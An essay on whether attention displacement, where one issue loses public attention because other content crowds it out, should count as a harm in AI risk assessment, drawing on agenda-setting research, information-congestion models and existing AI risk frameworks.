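# Attention displacement as a harm category in AI risk assessment

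## Attention, public agendas and AI risk assessment

Attention displacement occurs when an issue receives less attention than it otherwise would have because other content took its place. In a hypothetical town, one clerk reads letters from the public and passes anything urgent to the council. About 60 letters arrive in a normal month, and the clerk reads them all. Then a developer proposes a stadium. Residents on both sides use AI writing tools to set out their views, and 4,000 letters arrive in three weeks, all of them sincere and accurate. One is from a school nurse who has noticed signs of lead poisoning in children from one street. The clerk reads the letters in order of arrival and doesn't reach the nurse's until a month after the council has renewed its contract with the company that maintains the town's water pipes.

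The council voted without a warning that would have reached it in any other month, even though all 4,000 letters were accurate and nobody lied or came to believe anything false. AI risk assessment means working out in advance what damage an AI system might do, and the question is whether it should count a loss like this one as a harm.

"Attention displacement" is not an established term in AI governance. Most writers use distraction, diversion, flooding, crowding out or agenda-setting, with different meanings. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), distraction refers to the contested charge, made within AI debates, that talk of future dangers draws attention away from present harms. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a mathematical study of people who take advice from an AI system, uses "attention dilution" for cases where the advice leads a decision-maker to start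 looking into a low-stakes category and look less closely at the high-stakes ones. In that example, the decision-maker is still better off once the saved effort is counted, although the sorting gets worse. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes feeds so full of AI-written posts that readers fall back on celebrities and verified accounts, while ordinary participants become less visible.

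### Scarce attention

The classic statement of the scarcity behind all these cases comes from Herbert Simon's 1971 essay on designing organisations, which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and somebody has to decide how to allocate that attention.

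Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he teased his friends by telling them to work out what the *New York Times* cost them with their reading time included. The clerk has this problem because AI tools made letters far easier to write but no easier to read. Simon concluded that a computer or a new department relieves an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that rule, a program that condensed the stadium letters would help the clerk, but a program that wrote them adds to the load.

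He was not alarmed, though, because people had always lived among neighbours who could talk faster than anyone could refute them, and had worked out defences, such as his father's advice never to sign anything while the salesman is in the room. His calm is a useful check on the argument that follows. Paying attention to one thing always leaves out others, so scarcity alone cannot make an omission a harm.

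### What the public thinks about

News organisations ration space too. Zamith points out in *Agenda Setting Theory* that an American evening newscast often has just 22 minutes for the day's events. Even a website with no such limit has to put some story at the top. The political scientist Bernard Cohen said in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

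Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested that remark during the US presidential campaign of 1968 and published the result in 1972. According to *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009), they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate. They asked what concerned these voters most "regardless of what politicians say", and which two or three things the government should concentrate on. They then analysed political coverage in the nine news sources that Chapel Hill voters used: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The voters' ranking of issues almost perfectly matched the ranking of those issues by space, time and prominence in the news.

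The field's vocabulary comes from this study. The public agenda ranks issues by how important the public considers them at a given time, and the media agenda ranks them by coverage. Issue salience is how prominent or important an issue is to a person, a public or a news outlet. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage or emphasis on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers later widened the idea from the salience of whole issues to the salience of particular attributes of an issue or a candidate.

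The usual yardstick is a correlation between the two rankings, which runs from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to +1 (they are identical). For *n* issues without ties, where *d* is the gap between an issue's two ranks, the standard formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies and reports that the vast majority of comparisons between the news and public rankings of issues yield rank correlations of +.50 or better. His examples range from +.39 in a Japanese mayoral election to +.90 for the leading newspaper in Pamplona, Spain. With five issues, the correlation is +.90 if the public swaps the top two and otherwise follows the news, and still +.50 if it swaps the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth.

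McCombs and Shaw interpreted their result as one-way influence from news to voters, but the correlation could not establish that. Editors watch ratings and sales, so the public's concerns may have shaped the coverage. Outside events may also have shaped both. A war or an earthquake is important to journalists, voters and governments alike, so their agendas will agree even if none of them led the others. Weiss sets out both objections. The study also compared the combined ranking of 100 voters with the combined ranking of nine news sources, so the match does not show that any single voter changed priorities after reading a newspaper.

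Later researchers addressed some of these problems. They interviewed the same people repeatedly, in one case nine times during the 1976 election year, and tracked coverage and opinion over long periods to see which moved first. They also ran experiments, which rule out the reverse explanation that public concern drives coverage, because the experimenter decides what viewers see. In a series of experiments by Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder that McCombs describes, people who had watched heavy coverage of an issue such as inflation or arms control gave the president's record on it more weight when judging his overall performance. Together, these studies provide better support for the influence of news on salience than the 1968 study alone.

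Agenda-setting also has limits that bear directly on displacement. US news outlets covered the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal relentlessly, but the public didn't use it to judge how the president governed. McCombs attributes such failures to a low "need for orientation". People take cues from the news when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. The correlation between television's agenda and people's own was +.05 where that need was low and +.55 where it was high. A large volume of content can therefore dominate a channel without changing what its audience considers important.

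Everett Rogers and James Dearing urged researchers to study the policy agenda, the order in which governments take up issues, alongside the media and public agendas. An issue can fall down the policy agenda while the public still considers it important, and opinion polls would not show that change.

Researchers usually measure the public agenda with polls. The most-important-problem question asks people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans this since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, according to History News Network's *What Do You Think Is the Most Important Problem Facing This Country*. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% named government or poor leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. A month earlier, 10%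 had named immigration. Between the two polls, federal immigration agents killed two US citizens, and Gallup thinks attention to the killings likely contributed to the increase.

The same poll shows that an issue can rise on the public agenda in both parties with no sign of agreement about it. Mentions of immigration rose from 19% to 32% among Republicans and from 5% to 18% among Democrats, a 13-point increase in each party. Republicans mostly meant illegal immigration and border security, while Democrats mostly meant the conduct of the federal government.

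A survey question that asks people to name a problem records displacement only loosely. Naming one problem leaves less room for another, but some people evidently gave more than one answer in the monthly figures from Gallup (2026), where economic and non-economic problems together drew 105% in July. A problem's share can also fall because the problem eased, because people found a new one more pressing, or because they stopped hearing about it. Only the last of these is displacement, and the percentage looks the same in all three cases.

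### From a named harm to a threshold

AI risk assessment starts from a risk framework, a document in which a developer, regulator or standards body sets out which AI risks it wants assessed and how. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to writing their own frameworks and following a fixed sequence. They identify the serious risks a model poses and write scenarios for each. They then analyse each risk, partly by testing the model, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and begin again. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must define risk tiers in advance and in measurable terms, so that they cannot loosen their standards just before a release.

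The tests include misuse evaluations, which measure how far an AI system would help someone cause a specified harm. In an example from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the harm is a biological attack, and the scenario is a novice with basic technical training who uses a model to make a known biological agent. The evaluation measures how much useful help the model gives at five stages, from the idea to the release, including whether it can troubleshoot laboratory work. If the model gives "meaningful" help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards against misuse are in place.

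These thresholds have practical consequences. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that after recent tests the company could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

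When the same sequence is applied to the clerk's case, the first step does not identify a definite harm. If the harm is lead poisoning, the pipes caused it, and the model wrote nothing about it. If the harm is an unread letter, most people would hesitate to call that a harm at all. Each step needs a definite result from the one before, so the later steps fail too. The scenario has no attacker. An evaluator who asked the model for a letter about a stadium would get a polite, truthful one and would pass the model. There is no agreed number of letters that is too many for a clerk, so there is no threshold, and without a threshold nobody has a duty to act.

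Under its risk framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Attention displacement would struggle to meet at least the last three criteria, because crowded news and overfull inboxes predate advanced AI and their effects build up slowly. OpenAI dropped persuasion, a far more familiar worry, from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria.

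A harm can be named in a risk framework and still receive little attention. In May, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation, the EU Code's category for the AI-enabled distortion of beliefs and behaviour. But it has three tiers of risk for cyberattacks and for weapons, and none for manipulation, where the company calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) attributes part of the problem to the Code's wording. It found the reference to democratic processes too abstract to act on, and asked for concrete threats that an assessor could at least look for, such as vote suppression and disinformation campaigns.

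The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* gives a reason to question the filter. It argues that frameworks which test individual systems against individual thresholds cannot capture harms that accumulate over many interactions. Its main cases concern the mental health of individual users, but the same reasoning applies to 4,000 letters that are each harmless on their own. OpenAI gives a partial reply in a footnote, which explains that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A risk framework is also an agenda, and its readers have limited time. Adding a vague category to it may therefore displace attention from tests for biological weapons.

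Adding attention displacement to risk frameworks requires a strong case, and that case depends on several claims that could each be false. Public attention must be limited enough that one issue's gain is sometimes another's loss, and that loss must change what voters or officials do. AI systems must make such losses larger or more frequent. At least some of the losses must be wrongs, rather than the result of ordinary competition between true and interesting things. Finally, assessors must be able to measure the effect, or the frameworks will list a harm that no one can test for.

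## What attention displacement means and how it differs from persuasion

To say that the stadium letters cost the nurse her hearing is to compare two versions of the same month, one with those letters and one without. Attention displacement is the difference between the two:

*D* = *A*₀ − *A*₁

Here *A*₀ is the attention that issue B would have received without the added content, and *A*₁ is the attention it received with it. A positive *D* means B lost attention. *D* can also be negative, as when a film about a chemical spill leads viewers to look up their own tap water.

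Suppose a reader sees 100 posts a day, 20 of them about B, and someone adds 100 posts on unrelated subjects. If she still sees only 100 posts, chosen at random from the 200, she can expect 10 posts on B instead of 20, so *D* is 10. If she now sees all 200, B's share of her feed also halves, but she still sees 20 posts on B and *D* is zero. A falling share is therefore not enough to show displacement. Displacement can also happen while the share stays steady. If a new video game takes up half her evening and she sees only 50 of the original 100 posts, B can still make up 20% of what she sees, but she sees 10 posts on it instead of 20.

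*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) develops a general version of this example to explain junk mail. When *n* messages reach someone who examines φ of them at random, each has a φ/*n* chance of being read, and congestion begins only when φ is smaller than *n*. The recipient chooses φ by opening messages until the effort of one more outweighs what she expects to get from it, so the quality of the added posts matters as well as their number. If the extra 100 are so dull that the reader stops after 60 posts, she can expect to see six on B. If they are interesting enough that she reads 150, she can expect to see 15.

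Anderson and de Palma also assume that a recipient's response to one message doesn't depend on which others she has received. In their model, a sender can lose because nobody opens his letter, but not because a rival letter changes the reader's mind, so the model shows displacement without persuasion.

Real readers don't choose posts at random. *Slopaganda*, a 2025 article on AI-generated propaganda, points out that overloaded people select messages by features that aren't always relevant, and that threats and alarming content attract them more than most other content does. If the added posts are alarming enough to take 75 of the reader's 100 places, the original posts share the other 25, and B gets five of those.

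Any value of *D* also depends on the period it covers. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019), a mathematical study of how people divide their attention among sources, compares the total attention each source receives with and without a one-off intervention such as an advertisement. In one of its results, the advertised source gets more attention at first, but its totals with and without the advertisement eventually become equal. Over a long enough period, then, the advertisement displaces nothing. The nurse's letter also got its full reading, but a month late. The letter was meant to inform the council's vote, so *D* must count only the attention it received up to the day of the vote.

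What counts as attention also matters. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, suggest that exposure may be enough to change which issues people consider important, while changing how they interpret an issue probably takes closer attention. On that view, counting the posts a person sees is a reasonable start, though the count would include posts she scrolls past without paying attention.

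### Neighbouring effects

Several other effects could have left the council just as ignorant of the lead, or just as inactive. For each effect, the table gives a version of the story and a question that identifies it.

| Effect | A version of the lead story | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A consultant convinces councillors that the lead level is safe. | Did anyone come to believe or want something different about the issue? |
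| Framing | A report gives the result as "96% of homes within the limit" instead of "4% over it". | Did the presentation change while the information stayed the same? |
| Priming | After weeks of stadium news, voters judge the mayor by the stadium. | Did people start judging someone by a different standard? |
| Censorship | An official deletes the nurse's letter. | Did someone remove or block the message, or threaten its author? |
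| Confusion | Councillors receive a dozen contradictory lead readings. | Did people notice the issue but lose track of what was true? |
| Rhetorical distraction | Asked about lead, a councillor replies that the last council neglected the pipes too. | Did someone change the subject in reply to an argument? |
| Attention displacement | Thousands of stadium letters arrive first. | Would the issue have received more attention without the other content? |

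For AI, the most important distinction is between attention displacement and persuasion, because most existing tests of AI influence are designed to detect persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person could in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils a false belief. The stadium letters didn't persuade anyone of anything about lead, though they may well have persuaded somebody about the stadium.

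In economic theory, *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) distinguishes the extensive margin of persuasion (whether the receiver pays attention at all) from the intensive margin (how far the message moves a receiver who does). Displacement acts on the extensive margin of someone else's message by drawing attention away from it. The nurse might have convinced the council if the stadium letters hadn't taken up its attention.

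Some attention displacement counts as persuasion when persuasion is defined broadly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence "directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour". Under that definition, a government that fills a protest hashtag with recipes to keep people at home is persuading them, because it aims to change what they do. It may also be manipulating them, since the paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The stadium campaigners were open about what they wanted and were not trying to change what anyone did about lead. The category of manipulation could therefore cover some deliberate displacement, but not the accidental kind.

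Scheufele and Tewksbury describe the difference between agenda-setting and framing as "whether we think about an issue and how we think about it". This distinction works well for equivalence framing, in which the same facts appear in different words. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, recall the classic experiment in which people chose between responses to a disease that threatened to kill 600. All the participants had full information, but they avoided risk when the options were described in terms of lives saved and took risks when the same options were described in terms of lives lost.

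Many researchers also use "framing" to mean emphasizing some facts over others, and Cacciatore and colleagues complain that this makes framing hard to distinguish from agenda-setting and persuasion. They have a point, because an article that gives the stadium's jobs 20 paragraphs and its traffic one has shifted argument salience, the emphasis a text gives each argument within a single issue. Traffic has lost space to jobs much as lead lost it to the stadium. It still seems better to keep "attention displacement" for whole issues, because someone who has read the article knows there is a stadium question and can ask about traffic, but a councillor who has never heard of the lead doesn't know to ask about it.

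In Iyengar and Kinder's experiments, priming changed how viewers judged the president. It is more a possible consequence of displacement than a competing concept, and Scheufele and Tewksbury explain that many researchers treat it as an extension of agenda-setting. Displacement can do harm without priming, as in the example of the clerk, who wasn't judging anyone.

The border between attention displacement and censorship is disputed. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) said that China's government controls information through fear, friction and flooding. Fear means the threat of punishment, friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, and flooding buries it under distracting material. She counts all three as censorship, which makes sense if the question is what a government is trying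 to achieve. The question in the table separates removing a message from burying it, because the two leave different traces. Roberts told Henry Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that visible censorship can draw people towards the banned material, since it signals that the government has something to hide. Flooding removes nothing, so it gives no such signal and leaves no deleted message to restore.

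The term "flooding" also covers much that causes confusion. Roberts notes that flooding makes good information harder to tell from bad, and some researchers treat that as its main purpose. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 incidents of foreign interference in elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024. It found flooding in 63.7% of them, under the heading "Information Pollution", whose goal it describes as uncertainty and distrust. The figure is based on techniques that analysts had tagged from intelligence reports, so it measures how often operators flooded a channel, not how often the public then overlooked an issue or saw it and no longer knew what to believe.

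Whataboutism and related techniques are studied as forms of argument. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) defines a red herring as introducing another topic to divert the audience from the one under discussion, and whataboutism as charging an opponent with hypocrisy without answering their argument. A reader can identify either one from the text itself. In *ExTax*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a disinformation detector partly on the verdicts of four language models, which marked whether each text contained "Distraction", one of six persuasion strategies. A detector of this kind could check all 4,000 stadium letters and correctly find no distraction in any of them, because the letters displace attention through their number and timing.

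### Four forms

Diversion means promoting one subject to draw attention away from another. It requires a motive and a target but little content. For example, a mayor who knows that lead test results are due on Tuesday can announce a stadium that morning. To establish that this was diversion, an investigator would have to find out what the mayor knew. *A Framework for Information Disorder* (Ricard, Yañez and Hora, 2025), a review of 95 academic articles, describes online trolls as "attention hijackers" who push divisive or distracting content into comment threads and hashtags.

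People flood a channel by adding so much to it that a given item becomes hard to find or is rarely seen. Some have a target, like the Chinese government workers who post cheerful messages under false names during crises, while others, like senders of junk mail, have none. Anderson and de Palma point out that junk mailers take no account of the other senders they crowd out, and that recipients who screen out the clutter lose good messages with the bad. They report that 46% of the bulk mail delivered in the United States went unopened. Ricard and colleagues define flooding partly by its aim of obscuring critical narratives, which would exclude both junk mail and the stadium letters. But an unopened letter is equally lost whether or not anyone meant to obscure it, so purpose is better left out of the definition and considered when assigning blame.

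A selector, such as an editor, a ranking algorithm or an AI assistant, can displace an issue without adding any content, by giving its limited number of places to something else. If an assistant condensed the clerk's post into five lines a day and used all five for the stadium, the nurse's warning would disappear even in a month with 60 letters. Ricard and colleagues group omission with blocking and filtering as the inverse of flooding, but omission differs from blocking because another message takes the place of the omitted one, whereas blocking can leave a gap.

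Omission is also harder to quantify. With flooding, *A*₀ is what the reader would have seen without the added posts. A selector has to choose something, so *A*₀ depends on the alternative used for comparison, such as last month's algorithm, a random draw, or whatever the clerk would have picked after reading everything. These baselines can give different values of *D*, and sometimes different signs. Measuring how much an assistant has displaced therefore requires first specifying how it should have chosen, or at least how it might have.

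The clerk's problem was an overloaded queue. An institution that must deal with every item in turn delays items rather than losing them. With 2,000 letters ahead of hers and a clerk who reads 50 a day, the nurse waits 40 working days, which matters only if the decision is made within that time. Unlike a newspaper reader, a town hall can hire help or sort letters by urgency. But sorting makes the institution a selector, which can omit the wrong thing. Sorting also doesn't fully cure congestion. Anderson and de Palma's main conclusions about welfare stayed the same when they let recipients sort messages before opening them.

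### Hard cases

If a local actor's divorce takes the front page on the day the lead results come out, and lead gets less attention than it would have had, that is displacement, even though every word of the story is true. The definition does not consider truth or importance, because otherwise someone would have to decide what is trivial before anyone could measure displacement. As a result, displacement is extremely common, and a positive *D* does not imply that anyone did something wrong.

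A sporting event displaces other news without anyone intending it, so researchers find the Olympic Games useful as a source of competing news. This isn't diversion, because nobody holds the event to hide other news. But suppose that, on the night of a tournament final, a council publishes the results of its tests for lead in drinking water. The match would have taken place anyway, so the council's effect is the difference between the attention the results get that night and what they would have got on an ordinary day. The council has caused that loss by choosing the date, without adding any competing news.

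A sincere campaign for a rival cause is a more uncomfortable example. The parents of a child killed at a crossing ask for safer roads, and the local paper gives them the page it would have used to cover lead in the water. This is also displacement, though hardly anyone would want to stop the parents. The campaign's overall effect on attention to lead is uncertain in both size and direction. Some of the parents will be attending their first council meeting, and if they stay for the item on water, the campaign may bring lead more attention than it took away.

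A final example is a fabricated report that the developer bribed two councillors. It deceives the people who believe it, but it leaves everyone who reads it with less time for lead, including those who immediately recognise it as false. A correction repairs the false belief but may make the displacement worse, because it also takes up space. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing one group no story, a second group a true story that is equally gripping, and a third group the false one. The drop in attention to lead between the first and second groups would show the effect of any equally gripping story, and any further drop in the third group would be due to the falsehood. Mixed cases like this are probably normal in deliberate campaigns, since 74 of the 80 incidents that Pastor-Galindo and colleagues examined combined more than one strategy.

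### The argument in six premises

The case for counting attention displacement as a harm in AI risk assessment runs as follows:

1. Attention to one thing can reduce attention to another.
2. The loss alters decisions that matter.
3. People can cause it on purpose, and AI makes this easier or adds new routes.
4. The loss is sometimes a harm and not ordinary competition.
5. Present assessments do not record it.
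6. Assessors can measure it well enough to assess it.

If AI adds little to attention displacement, the problem belongs to media regulators and town halls rather than AI developers. The conclusion that risk assessments should include displacement is true but changes nothing if they already record the effect. Even if all six premises hold, the argument gives a reason to include displacement but doesn't establish how it should rank beside a biological attack.

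The claim that attention is rivalrous seems almost too obvious to test. *A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* (2024) points out that one person can learn a fact without leaving less of it for others, but a writer who catches a reader's attention may leave less of it for other writers. *Attention is all they need* (2024) reports an old objection from psychology, that calling attention a "limited resource" only renames what it is supposed to explain. Psychologists infer a bottleneck from the fact that people select, then cite the bottleneck to explain why they select. This is more of a problem for theories of the mind than for the premise that attention is rivalrous, which needs only a difference between *A*₀ and *A*₁. Still, it is a good reason not to argue from finite hours alone, because the reader who sees all 200 posts has finite hours too.

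A loss of attention may also be harmless. Someone who sees 10 posts about B instead of 20 may have learned all she needed from the first post. The nurse's case is different because there was only one letter.

The premise about purpose and AI contains two claims. Governments and press offices were drawing attention away from things long before language models, so the new part concerns cost and reach. In Anderson and de Palma's model, it pays to send a message if its chance of being read, multiplied by the sender's gain from a reading, covers the cost of sending:

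(φ/*n*) × π ≥ γ

Here π is the gain and γ is the cost. When γ falls and the recipient reads no more than before, people with less to gain also start sending, so *n* rises and everyone's chance of being read falls. AI could have this effect by making messages easier to write, even if nobody intends harm, as in the clerk's town, and an argument that relies on deliberate misuse would miss that case.

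Whether the loss is a wrong depends partly on consent. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a tax on capturing attention. It discusses the idea that attention is a common resource like air or water, and notes that a notification or a person shouting nearby is hard to ignore. Capturing someone's attention against their will may injure them. The clerk, however, was paid to read letters, and the people who suffered were children who had never seen the letters.

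*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts persuasion as successful when it significantly shifts opinion, and Gemini-3-Pro reached a success rate of 98.8% in its attitude-reversal experiment. A test like this can miss attention displacement, because a model that kept its users off a subject altogether would not shift their opinions about it and would look harmless.

Attention displacement is difficult to measure because attention is mostly hidden. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026), an economic study of cues such as displays and recommendations, notes that direct observation of attention is rare and costly, and aims to infer the influence of such cues from people's choices alone. Researchers can also use surveys or records of what appeared in a feed. All of these methods still require an estimate of *A*₀, the attention that B would have received in the counterfactual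 month.

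## Does attention to one issue reduce attention to another?

The argument's first premise is that attention to one issue can reduce attention to another. Researchers have good evidence that extra coverage makes people care and talk more about an issue. They know much less about where that added attention comes from, because finding out requires also tracking issues that didn't get extra coverage.

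### Altered newscasts and scheduled articles

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) describes an experiment in which 28 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched recordings of the previous evening's news in offices at Yale University over most of a week in November 1980. The researchers told participants that the aim was to learn how the public evaluates news programmes, but they had edited the tapes. One group saw 18 minutes of inserted stories about weaknesses in American defence, spread over several days, and the other group saw nothing about defence. Before and afterwards, everyone answered four questions about each of eight national problems, including how important it was and how much they talked about it. The answers gave each problem a score from 4 to 20.

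Defence rose from sixth place to second, behind inflation, in the first group and kept the same position in the other group. The researchers repeated the experiment in February 1981 with three new groups. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw extra defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw extra pollution stories. Extra stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants had already given inflation an average of 18.5 points out of 20.

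Iyengar and colleagues normally cut a story for each one they inserted, so the experiment also offers a small test of displacement. When defence climbed from sixth to second, four other problems had to end up below it, even if nobody cared any less about them. The scores are more informative because all eight could have risen together. Compared with the group that saw no defence stories, the defence group's scores moved less favourably for five of the other seven problems, more favourably for one and equally for one. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 13 people in one group and 15 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. In *News That Matters*, the book that grew out of this work, Iyengar and Kinder drew the stronger conclusion that issues the national news ignores lose credibility with viewers. The 1982 figures are compatible with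 that conclusion but don't establish it.

An experiment on a few dozen people in a converted office also cannot show how news coverage affects a national debate. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to take part in experiments that could. For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water, and two to five outlets volunteered to cover it together. The journalists picked a specific subject within the area and wrote their articles in advance, which ruled out breaking news. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar events and flipped a coin to decide in which week the outlets would publish the articles, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets ran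 their normal coverage.

The coin flip matters because editors normally run a story when they think people are already interested in it. Since chance decided the week, a surprise event was as likely to fall in the week without the articles as in the week with them. The researchers also avoided predictable disruptions. For example, they would not have run an immigration experiment during a two-week period when the president was due to speak on immigration. They completed 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, and stopped when the combined result reached a level of statistical certainty they had chosen beforehand.

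On the first day, Twitter posts in the policy area rose by 19.4%. Over six days the articles produced 13,166 additional posts, which King and colleagues report as an increase of about 62.7%. That percentage compares the extra posts from all six days with the volume of a single average day. Measured against the volume of the whole period, the increase was 10.4%, which is still a large effect for about three articles in small publications. About 3,300 more people than usual joined the discussion on the first day, so the increase didn't just come from a few enthusiasts posting more often. The effect was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and across regions. It had disappeared by the sixth day.

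These extra posts may not have reduced posting on other subjects. Someone who reads about water can post about it without posting less about football. King and colleagues counted posts only in the area they were promoting, not in the other ten, and they chose quiet weeks, when an article faces the least competition. They also point out that a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about 100 times as much Twitter activity as one of their experiments, so the platform had room for a few thousand more posts about water.

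Their experiments used Twitter to record how the public reacted to the press. Newer research also treats platforms as setting the agenda. One example is Kim and Anderson's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Social Media* (2025), whose title is adapted from McCombs and Shaw's 1972 paper. Each reader has limited time for the posts on a platform, even though the number of posts can grow almost without end.

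### Carrying capacity

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) gave the best-known account of how issues compete for attention. They treated public attention as a scarce resource and argued that the "public arenas" where people debate social problems, such as the news media, each have a finite "carrying capacity". Success in one arena helps a problem in the others, so attention to it can grow quickly. That growth slows because space runs out, other problems compete for it, and the problem needs new drama to stay interesting.

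Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that people have a limited supply of concern, which goes first to problems that affect them directly, so they may have little "surplus compassion" left for other people's. On this account, a family worried about losing its home may stop following a famine abroad even though it has plenty of time to watch the news.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that agenda-setting is a zero-sum process, in which one issue gains attention only at the expense of others. Zhu accepted that cable channels and specialist magazines had created more space for news. But he saw little evidence that the number of issues in the news had grown as a result, and he thought the audience's capacity to follow issues was much harder to expand. On average, people name at most four or five important problems, even when surveys let them name as many as they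 like.

Earlier researchers had usually tracked one issue at a time, comparing its coverage with the share of people who called it the most important problem. Zhu objected that this treats each issue as if it had the public to itself. In a preliminary test, leaving out the competing issues exaggerated the effect of an issue's own coverage by between 30% and 78%. His model includes the competitors:

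Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Q*ᵢ) − *c* Σ(*N*ᵢ × *P*)

*P* is the percentage of the public most concerned about the main issue, and Δ*P* is its weekly change. *M* is the number of news stories about that issue. For each competing issue *i*, *Q*ᵢ is the percentage most concerned about it and *N*ᵢ is the number of stories about it. All the quantities on the right side of the equation come from the previous week. The first sum represents recruitment, in which coverage of the main issue shifts people's concern to it from other issues. The second represents defection, in which coverage of other issues shifts people's concern away from the main one. The coefficients *b* and *c* measure the strength of the two effects, and Zhu estimated them separately for each pair of issues.

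Suppose 20% of a town is most concerned about lead and 40% about a stadium, and the local paper runs 5 stories a week about lead and 10 about the stadium. If *b* and *c* are both 0.01, recruitment adds 0.01 × 5 × 40 = 2 percentage points to lead and defection removes 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 2 points, so concern about lead stays at 20%. If the paper then doubles its stadium coverage, defection rises to 4 points and concern about lead falls to 18% in a week, even though the paper still runs 5 stories about lead. A researcher who tracked only lead coverage could not explain the fall.

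Zhu tested the model on the 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991 and on the three issues that most worried Americans: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three evening newscasts, and used 16 national polls to measure public concern. The results for the deficit and the war matched his predictions. Deficit news drew public attention away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again while American-led forces were building up.

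Stories about the deficit and the war increased concern about the recession rather than reducing it, probably because reporters covering either one often speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu still called competition the norm, since four of the six relationships he tested had the sign he expected. But only two of those four were statistically significant, and both concerned the deficit and the war. The study therefore offers one clear case of two issues competing for attention and one clear case of an issue gaining attention from coverage of its competitors.

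Even the clear case is weaker than it looks, because Zhu derived 48 weekly readings from only 16 polls by drawing straight lines between polling dates, so the readings aren't independent. He also acknowledged that his three issues accounted for only 40% of the public's answers, and that a pattern in national totals may not describe what any individual did. People who stopped naming the deficit could have switched to crime or drugs, while those who started naming the war could have previously had no opinion. The polls also asked for the most important problem, so someone as worried about the deficit as before may stop naming it when a war breaks out.

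The same problem affects the longest record available, Gallup's most-important-problem polls. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used the polls from 1958 to 2020 to examine whether American public issues mostly compete, help one another or exist side by side. Competition was the most common relationship, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a summary from the research centre that Zhu directs. The summary also describes earlier work in which Peng, Zhu and a group of computer scientists found competition among issues on social media, and later found cooperation there too. Social media data avoid the forced choice of a survey question, so the finding of cooperation deserves some weight.

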